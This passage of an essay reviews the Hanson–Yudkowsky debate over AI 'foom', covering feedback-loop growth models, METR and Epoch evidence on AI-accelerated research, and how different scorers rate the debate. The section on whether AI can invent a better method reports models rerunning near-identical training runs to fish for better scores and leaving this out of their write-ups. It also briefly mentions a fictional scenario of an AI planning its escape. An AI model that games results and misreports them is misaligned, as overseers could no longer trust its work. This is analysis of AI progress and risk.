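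Christiano made predictions for the next five years, and most have held up so far. He expected AI to speed up research by programming and running experiments much as people do, often by trying many things in small steps. He expected fairly smooth trends, and thought the most impressive systems would come from large laboratories spending at least hundreds of millions of dollars on computing. He also predicted that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, and more likely about a trillion. This last prediction is hard to judge because what customers pay for AI differs from the value they get from it.

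### A model of the feedback loop

A simple growth model shows what the dispute over speed depends on. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, meaning how much a company can do with a given set of chips, and let *K* be all the research effort that has gone into it so far. Suppose that

*S* = *K*^*r*

Each time research effort doubles, software quality doubles *r* times. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software gives the company more AI researchers, or better ones, so effort accumulates in proportion to *S*:

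d*K*/d*t* = *cS* = *cK*^*r*

To double *S*, the company has to multiply *K* by 2^(1/*r*). If *r* isn't exactly one, getting from *K*₁ to *K*₂ takes a time of

(*K*₂^(1−*r*) − *K*₁^(1−*r*)) ÷ (*c*(1−*r*))

For the next doubling, both *K*₁ and *K*₂ are 2^(1/*r*) times as large, so each doubling takes 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes six months.

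| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings, about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 511 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 8.5 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3.0 months | 1.7 years |

When *r* is 2, the doublings get shorter so fast that the formula reaches infinity after about twenty months. Real growth would hit limits before then, because signals can travel only so fast between chips and there must be some best program for any fixed set of hardware.

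The model gives steady exponential growth only when *r* = 1, which looks like Yudkowsky's keyhole, but that is because it assumes the company never gets more chips. If computing power grows at a steady rate *g* and speeds up research in proportion, and *r* is below one, software growth settles at the rate *rg*/(1−*r*). With *r* at 0.5, software grows as fast as computing power, and with *r* at 0.8, it grows four times as fast. So steady growth doesn't require *r* to be exactly one as long as people keep adding resources at a steady rate, which they have done so far. This supports Hanson's reading of the past but is less reassuring about the future, because once *r* is above one and AI does the research, progress speeds up even without new resources.

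At *r* = 0.5, the software keeps gaining the same amount every six months. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last, but improvement never stops, so "peter out" isn't quite right for low values either.

The model covers the speed of takeoff but not its locality. Five companies with the same *r* and the same starting point would take off together.

### How strong the feedback is

Nobody knows whether *r* is above one. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, put it at about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In the model, the second doubling would take 17 months at the bottom of that range and 3.6 months at the top.

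The range is wide because estimates of how much better methods add each year vary a great deal, as the discussion of algorithmic progress showed. Suppose accumulated research effort doubles every year. If better methods make a company's chips three times as effective each year, *r* is ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.6. A 1.57-fold gain would make *r* about 0.65, and a tenfold gain would make it about 3.3. Researchers who accept the same model can therefore disagree about whether it predicts an explosion.

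Limited computing power could also slow self-improvement, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI ask how much AI progress would speed up if a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers, all worked on it. They argue that both sides of the debate over this question rely on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments would be the best way to improve the evidence. For example, an experiment could give research teams different amounts of computing power and compare their progress.

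Whitfill had already tried to answer the question with company data in a 2025 paper with Cheryl Wu, but the data fitted two different assumptions. Extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips quite well if the size of experiments doesn't matter, but they hardly help if useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models.

Partial automation also limits the gain. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

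1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If half of a job is done ten times as fast, the whole job is done only 1.8 times as fast. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's reports of how much more code it was producing in 2026. If coding used to take half of everyone's time, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, code output can't more than double. A much larger rise suggests that some of the new code is for things that weren't worth doing before. This was Kwa's own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

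Knowing *p* would help. Epoch AI has divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Repeating those ratings over time would show whether automation is spreading evenly or stalling on a few tasks.

### Longer tasks

The best-known evidence on speed comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then had AI models attempt the same tasks.

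In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Those two figures imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months, though the tasks changed in between. METR's 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, so progress on this measure has sped up a lot.

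Statisticians have looked for flaws in the measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the performance of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement, while rising from 30 minutes to 5 hours took much more. This makes some of the early progress less impressive, but it doesn't explain the recent speed-up, because models had already passed the 2-to-30-minute range by early 2025.

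The trend is also more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for the fact that METR often had only a few human attempts at a task, or none that succeeded. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were too long or too short by about as much as people's times differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. The trend itself could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, who would finish them faster.

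A more serious objection is that these tasks aren't much like real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections based on METR's tasks with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their own companies. In one projection, the best models of September 2026 complete 27-hour tasks 80% of the time. According to Naam, that is 133 times the length OpenAI found for its own research work and 177 times Google's figure, which puts the real horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October.

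Some of the difference may come from tasks that nobody could complete. If more than a fifth of the requests at a company are impossible or badly specified, no AI can complete 80% of the requests. Naam discusses this objection, and such tasks probably don't account for a gap of more than a hundredfold. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and 80% reliability is a much stricter standard than 50%.

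### Faster research at Anthropic

METR also tried to measure the feedback directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks.

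According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but was very unsure. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it did so to avoid helping other AI developers.

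This report greatly changed some forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that progress at Anthropic was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario about AI taking over AI research. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied a less than 4% chance of such a large speedup by November. The speedup also came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*.

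All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Their simpler methods, which extend recent trends, give July or September 2027 based on AI's judgment about research, late 2027 based on how much of its research Anthropic has automated, and mid-2028 based on how much faster employees say AI makes them. Their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

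The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because several rely on data from one company. Some of those data are employees' own estimates. The update was written quickly and warns that its modelling may contain errors.

We also can't infer *r* from a speed-up of 1.7. While AI is taking over more of the work, progress speeds up even if returns are diminishing, because the company is in effect hiring many new researchers. That source of acceleration ends once AI does all the work. Whether the doublings then keep getting shorter depends on *r* and on how much the researchers need more chips. So the November evidence makes a big acceleration over the next year or two more likely, but it doesn't show that the acceleration would become a foom.

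### Can AI invent a better method?

Self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense requires new ideas as well as faster coding. Epoch AI tested whether AI can produce such ideas in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which Owen and Bye (2026) summarise. Epoch picked a recent training technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked two AI models that had never seen the paper on this technique to invent one that beat an existing method. Each model had 3,000 hours on a graphics chip and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.

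Neither model came close to matching the human technique. The method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the method's slower training and excluding a part that broke the rules. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described in its working as done "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The models barely mentioned this in their write-ups, or left it out. Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training scored higher but still fell short of the original, which suggests that carrying out a good idea is also hard for them.

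This is one task, and Epoch AI chose a target it already knew was a success. Human researchers try many ideas that fail, and few researchers could match a good paper on demand in a few weeks. Owen and Bye also say that the models did far better than those of a year earlier would have. But an AI that misreports its experiments is a poor basis for a self-improving loop, because later work would build on false results.

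Other tests showed the same weakness. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes two case studies in which AI agents worked on research questions with no published answers. The agents managed all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

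AI is therefore very good at the parts of research that a computer can check, and much weaker at deciding what to try and whether it worked. This fits Christiano's picture better than a sudden threshold. It would no longer fit if judgment turned out to be the last ability AI lacked and AI gained it all at once.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Anthropic mathematician and Claude wrote their November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Yudkowsky had allowed for such a proof. In September 2021 Richard Ngo wrote that he expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of science while still far from fully general, and that Yudkowsky seemed to disagree. Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends". He didn't accept that an AI would design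 tiny machines that protein-built factories could make before then, because that ability, unlike a proof, would let an AI take over the world.

So the proof neither refutes him nor does much to confirm his view, since he only said that it could happen. It does count against anyone who thought that solving the hardest problems in mathematics would require an AI that had already redesigned itself, because people trained this one and a person worked with it.

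Yudkowsky and Soares have since made self-improvement less central. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tells a story in which a large company runs an AI overnight on 200,000 chips to work on famous unsolved math problems, and the AI begins planning its escape during the run. This scenario is very different from the "brain in a box in a basement". They treat the route to superintelligence as hard to predict but the outcome as easy to predict, so their conclusion no longer depends on Yudkowsky having been right in 2008 about how an AI would get there.

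Hanson returned to foom in 2023 and still found it very unlikely, because he thought it required several unusual things to happen together. An AI would have to find a way of improving itself that was far better than anybody else's, the method would have to keep working over an enormous range and for nearly every kind of task, and the AI's owners would have to fail to notice until too late. The evidence from 2026 weakens one part of this argument, since AI now seems to be speeding up AI research. But the gains have come from thousands of people and AIs working on many separate improvements, and the owners are watching the gains closely and publishing graphs of them.

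### Byrnes's case for a later foom

Steven Byrnes thinks both sides have been looking at the wrong kind of AI. He expects language models to keep improving but never to match the human brain in some important ways. People invented mathematics, science and companies without text to learn them from, and he thinks somebody will find a more efficient AI method by working out how the brain does this. In 2025 he guessed that after this method first clearly worked, reaching superintelligence would take no more than about thirty person-years of research. Self-improvement could make this faster, but he doesn't think it is necessary.

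His doubts about language models are partly about whether they can build on their own discoveries. Suppose a model gives each possible next word a probability *p*ᵢ, writes a huge amount of text that way, and then trains on all of it. Training looks for new probabilities *q*ᵢ that make

−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

as small as possible, and the best choice is *q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ. The model ends up exactly where it started. To learn anything, it needs some way of telling its good ideas from its bad ones. Byrnes has suggested that it could think for a while and train only on its conclusions, but he expects that it would learn some of its own mistakes, become confident in them, and gradually get worse.

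One reply is that a company could have a million copies of a model do real work for a week, run experiments, have people review the results, and train the next model on whatever held up. Knowledge would then build up from one model to the next, as it does between human generations. The Riemann proof shows that AI can go well beyond its training data when a computer checks the answers, but Byrnes is concerned about fields with no such check, where the 2026 tests still support his view. He has admitted that he would probably have been surprised by how much language models can now do.

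Byrnes's prediction is hard to test because it concerns a method nobody has invented. More progress from language models wouldn't count against it, because he expects that. Better evidence against it would be a language model that opened up a new field of science, with its own concepts, in an area where nothing can quickly confirm the answers. A brain-like method that needed years of refinement and enormous data centres to beat existing systems would also count against it. The new method might also come from AI researchers at several companies at once. It would then arrive when there were already many other powerful AIs, and whoever found it first would have much less time alone with it than Yudkowsky imagined.

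## Why scorers of the debate reach different totals

A foom could still happen, so anyone who scores the debate today has to use the smaller predictions that Hanson and Yudkowsky made while arguing about it. 1a3orn did this in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* and gave Hanson a narrow win. Others who know the debate well have favored Yudkowsky or split the points. The scorers mostly agree about what has happened since 2008, but they count different statements, read them differently and want the score for different purposes.

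### How the 2023 audit worked

1a3orn scored both men on a single book, the 2013 collection of the debate, to avoid picking out only someone's best or worst predictions and to have a baseline for comparison. 1a3orn considered only claims on which strong evidence had arrived in the roughly fifteen years since the debate began, and mostly kept those that the book affirms more than once. 1a3orn skimmed some parts, such as those on the origin of life, and thought missing a statement was a more likely mistake than misjudging one.

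For each claim, 1a3orn asked who would have been more surprised by what followed, a believer in Hanson's view or a believer in Yudkowsky's. This test doesn't require proving a claim false. The company behind Cyc still seemed to have customers in 2023, and its approach could in principle recover, but people who expected great things from it have been much more surprised than people who didn't.

| Claim, worded so that Yudkowsky agrees | 1a3orn's ruling |
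|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky |
| AI will come before ems | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| AIs won't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson |
| Improving one AI project won't help others much | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
| AI can do without most human knowledge | Too unclear to call |
| Simple designs will work across many fields | Depends on the reading |

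1a3orn found the first five topics fairly easy to judge and concluded that Hanson "probably does a little better". 1a3orn could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson, depending on how the topics are weighted. A tie would require weighting Cyc heavily, and 1a3orn thought it would be odd not to give computing power more weight. 1a3orn had planned a section of suggestive items that didn't quite qualify, but dropped most of it because it might look like an attempt to sway the result.

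In the audit, 1a3orn also saw the results as support for Hanson's method. Hanson argued that people can't tell a theory that really explains the past from one fitted to it afterwards, so they should rely on ideas that have already made successful predictions. He used ordinary economics to predict that AI designs would converge and that competitors would benefit from each other's advances, and he was right. Yudkowsky based his forecasts about computing partly on human evolution and skull size, and they mostly failed. This is some support for Hanson's approach, but his two successes are closely related. His forecast that AI was a century away, which also extended past trends, has held up badly and isn't on the audit's list.

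### Other verdicts

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a commenter replying to the audit, apparently Paul Christiano, gives Yudkowsky an "obvious advantage" on short timelines and very general architectures. The commenter gives Hanson the same advantage on the importance of computing power, massive capital investment and large projects that sell their output to the world, and thought that on each point one man had been "clearly super wrong" and the other basically right.

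This verdict differs from the audit's partly because it covers different claims. Timelines aren't on 1a3orn's list, since Yudkowsky refused to name a decade in the book. Giving him the point makes sense if it's enough that Hanson expected AI to take so long, but less sense if Yudkowsky needed a forecast of his own. The commenter also disagreed with the audit on two claims it does cover, and would have given Yudkowsky the one on exchanging learned content and Hanson the one on human knowledge.

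While arguing with Christiano in late 2021, Yudkowsky claimed to have come off better than Hanson "compared to the way that history went". He thought AlphaGo and its successors had surprised people with Hanson's gradualist outlook, even if those people later described the programs in a way that made them seem unsurprising. He didn't go through the debate claim by claim.

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel asks how far people should trust Yudkowsky's forecasts of disaster. He treats the 2008 debate as one of several occasions when Yudkowsky made dramatic predictions with too much confidence. His other examples include Yudkowsky's 1999 expectation that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and his 2001 guess that his own team's AI would surpass humans around 2008 or 2010.

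Garfinkel thinks Hanson's side of the debate fits the following decade better, because computing power and data were so important. But his main complaint is that Yudkowsky's arguments were too weak for such an extreme conclusion. One of those arguments is that the small size of the human genome might mean a program as capable as a person could be fairly short. Garfinkel replies that even if the program were short, computing power could still be the main obstacle to building it.

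Garfinkel calls his examples cherry-picked and says that a fuller survey would give a better impression of Yudkowsky. In his notes, he describes Cyc as a clear dead end and grants that some of Yudkowsky's views were more reasonable than Hanson's. He also attributes to Yudkowsky a prediction of growth by twenty orders of magnitude, which Yudkowsky had disowned. Garfinkel quotes the disclaimer in a note but thinks that ten orders of magnitude, with some delay, would still be a very extreme prediction. Richard Ngo objected that working on new questions leads to a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided making big claims.

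In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander writes that Christiano has taken over the case for gradual change from Hanson, whom he considers less relevant because ems have progressed slowly. Treating Christiano as Hanson's successor makes sense if the debate was about speed, as in Alexander's summary, where Hanson expects change over decades and Yudkowsky expects it within hours or a few years. It makes less sense if the debate was about whether one project would get far ahead, because Hanson expected very fast growth too. Christiano also isn't firmly on the slow side, since Alexander reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

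Another reader reread the debate after the audit and thought Yudkowsky did better. The reader thought he had made a few major mistakes, such as dismissing large, simple neural networks, but that most of his arguments could be repaired. The reader didn't know how to defend Hanson's position. Judging the debate this way favours the view that is easier to update, whereas 1a3orn's test favours the view that would have left its believers less surprised.

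Some people want a score to help them decide how worried to be about AI. 1a3orn says Hanson puts the chance of doom below 1% and Yudkowsky puts it above 99%. Commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* replied that the two men mean different things by doom, because many people would call even Hanson's optimistic future, in which AIs replace humans, a disaster. So if Hanson won on the items in the audit, that wouldn't show that people are safe.

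More recent scoring doesn't always cover the same predictions. For example, *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* revisits a later essay by Yudkowsky, so its results can't simply be added to a score for the 2008 debate.

### How one ruling can change the winner

Some invented numbers show how sensitive a total can be. Take the five items that 1a3orn found fairly easy to judge, and give each one odds with Hanson's side first. Say 1:4 for Cyc, 1:2 for ems, 3:1 for exchanging learned content, 3:1 for sharing improvements and 5:1 for computing power. Odds of 3:1 mean that what happened was three times as likely on Hanson's view as on Yudkowsky's. If the items are independent, the total is

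1/4 × 1/2 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 45/8 ≈ 5.6

This favours Hanson by about 5.6 to 1. Someone who started at even odds between the two views would now be about 85% confident in Hanson's.

But several commenters thought that Yudkowsky should have won the item on exchanging learned content. If a scorer agrees with them and changes its odds from 3:1 to 1:3, the total becomes

1/4 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 3 × 5 = 5/8

and it favours Yudkowsky by 1.6 to 1. Reversing this one item changes the total ninefold, because Hanson loses a factor of three and Yudkowsky gains one. 1a3orn didn't calculate odds in this way, but a simple count has the same weakness, since Hanson's lead of three to two becomes a loss by two to three.

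Small biases can also change the winner. Suppose a scorer who likes economic arguments overstates the odds for Hanson by a factor of 1.5 on each of five items. Hardly anyone would notice this on a single item, but together the errors multiply to about 7.6. Correcting for them would turn odds of 5.6 to 1 for Hanson into about 1.35 to 1 for Yudkowsky.

### Counting the same success twice

Multiplying the odds is only valid if the items are independent. If *M* is one man's view of AI, and *A* and *B* are two things that later happened, then

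P(*A* and *B* | *M*) = P(*A* | *M*) × P(*B* | *A*, *M*)

The calculation above leaves *A* out of the last term, which is fine if learning that *A* happened wouldn't change how strongly someone who believes *M* expects *B*. But the two items on sharing clearly don't meet this condition. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* describes one as mirroring the other, and both depend heavily on whether AI developers settle on a common design.

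Suppose Hanson's view implied a 90% chance that developers would settle on a common design, and Yudkowsky's implied 30%. Suppose also that both kinds of sharing become easy if developers settle on a common design, and neither does otherwise. Each kind of sharing then favors Hanson by 3:1 on its own, but the two together also favor him by only 3:1, because anyone who has seen one should already expect the other. Multiplying the two ratios gives him 9:1 for a single correct prediction. Counting that prediction only once reduces his lead in the original example from 5.6:1 to about 1.9:1.

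Hanson's mistakes overlap too. He admired Cyc and expected ems to come first partly because he thought a mind's power lay mostly in a mass of detail. If a scorer treats these as one mistake at 1:4, and still counts the success on sharing only once, Hanson's lead rises back to 3.75 to 1. The items probably overlap only partly.

Scorers can't tell from the outcomes alone how much the predictions overlap, because that depends on why Hanson and Yudkowsky made them. Ngo similarly wrote in a reply to Garfinkel that when someone estimates more than one thing, it matters a lot whether the errors are correlated, so people have to look at an expert's reasons as well as the expert's confidence.

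### Predictions that are too vague to score

A reviewer of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* distinguished forecasters, who accurately predict the future, from astrologers, who write things that readers later interpret as correct predictions. The reviewer argued that if people still seriously disagree about a prediction after the time for judging it has come, "it might have been astrology the whole time".

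The verdict on how many insights AI needs depends on how the claim is read. When a commenter challenged the ruling on it, 1a3orn suggested several readings. If the claim is that many people in different places will make the improvements, the evidence favours Hanson. If it is that the finished AI will have an elegant design, the evidence seems to favour Yudkowsky, though 1a3orn wasn't happy with the word "elegant". The claim might also mean that progress comes in small steps, or that people can recognise a deep insight when they have one, but 1a3orn thought those readings were too ambiguous or difficult to call.

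Reading each statement in context helps, but it can also change the score. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* took Hanson's praise of Cyc to mean that he expected every skill to need a lot of custom engineering. On that reading, deep learning shouldn't have worked at all, and Hanson would lose much more than the Cyc item. 1a3orn agreed that Hanson had expected skills to be harder to acquire than Yudkowsky had, and that this could easily be another point for Yudkowsky, but thought the claim was too imprecise to score.

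People can also choose how to measure progress after it has happened. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year, although nobody can measure it well at the time. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, but its rise from 66 to 200 changes all of society. Once researchers find the right measure, gradualists can say progress was smooth all along, while everyone else remembers a sudden jump.

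One remedy is to fix the terms in advance. A critic of Yudkowsky's claim to a good record replied, "Log score or it didn't happen." A log score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecaster who gave no probability can't be scored. One commenter on the audit bet that somebody would match GPT-4 with very simple code, and another then set up a prediction market on it with a deadline of 2026, though somebody still has to decide what counts as simple.

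Applying this standard strictly would leave almost nothing of the 2008 debate to score. One of Yudkowsky's defenders also pointed out that critics who refuse to count his loosely worded successes shouldn't count his loosely worded failures. But a few claims are clear enough to score without probabilities. Yudkowsky clearly did better than Hanson on whether AI or ems would make more progress, and clearly did badly on whether people would build human-level AI on anything like a 1996 desktop computer.

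### Whether deep learning contradicts both men

Yudkowsky placed the debate on a single spectrum when he said that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's view than his own was. Some critics reply that deep learning doesn't fit on that spectrum because it contradicts both men in different ways. Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to need so much data and computing power, and Hanson didn't expect one simple method to learn so many skills.

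A scorer might rate each view out of ten on two scales, where a ten on the first means that a simple method can learn almost anything and a ten on the second means that AI needs vast amounts of data and computing power. If Yudkowsky gets 7 and 1, Hanson gets 2 and 7, and deep learning gets 9 and 9, then Yudkowsky is off by 2 and 8, for a total of 10, and Hanson is off by 7 and 2, for a total of 9. Hanson wins narrowly. But if the scorer counts the first scale double, Yudkowsky's error is 12 and Hanson's is 16, so Yudkowsky wins easily. The evidence doesn't determine how much weight each scale should get.

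A scorer can still ask which man would have been more surprised by each feature of deep learning, but this only compares the two views and doesn't show that either was good. If Hanson's view had implied a 2% chance of the rise of deep learning and Yudkowsky's a 1% chance, the odds would favour Hanson by 2 to 1, even though both views made it very unlikely. A third view that implied a 50% chance would be favoured over Hanson's by 25 to 1.

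Some people held something like a third view. Yudkowsky has credited Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, with predicting that deep learning would work at all, and Amodei with foreseeing GPT-3. Hanson and Yudkowsky both look poor compared with them, but good compared with most people in 2008, who didn't think much about machine intelligence.

### The period they argued about hasn't arrived

The commenter who split the points thought it reasonable to postpone judgment on most of the other questions, because "we're not yet in the end of days". Hanson and Yudkowsky were mainly arguing about what would happen once machines could do nearly all mental work, which they can't do yet.

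Hanson's main forecast also remains untested. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later summary in which he expects the world economy to enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries. He thinks the transition would last roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster.

Yudkowsky told Christiano that he expected life to go on much as normal until a sudden catastrophe. Christiano replied that if they both expected the same things over the next five years, Yudkowsky shouldn't claim afterwards that the world had looked the way he said it would. By the same rule, Hanson shouldn't get much credit for each year without a foom if Yudkowsky didn't expect one that year.

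The smaller claims still matter when they are steps in the larger argument. Yudkowsky expected one project to get far ahead partly because he thought a mind would need little hardware and its improvements would be hard to pass on to other projects. Evidence against those steps weakens his case for a local takeoff, although he could still be right for another reason. Cyc's failure is much weaker evidence about takeoff, even though it is one of the easiest items to score.

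Even the final outcome might not settle the debate. If Hanson gave a sudden, overwhelming jump a chance of exactly 1% and Yudkowsky gave it 10%, the two limits Hanson mentioned in 2008, such a jump would favour Yudkowsky by 10 to 1. Its absence would favour Hanson by only 99 to 90, or 1.1 to 1. But Yudkowsky's figure could have been much higher. If it was 90%, the absence of a jump would favour Hanson by about 10 to 1.
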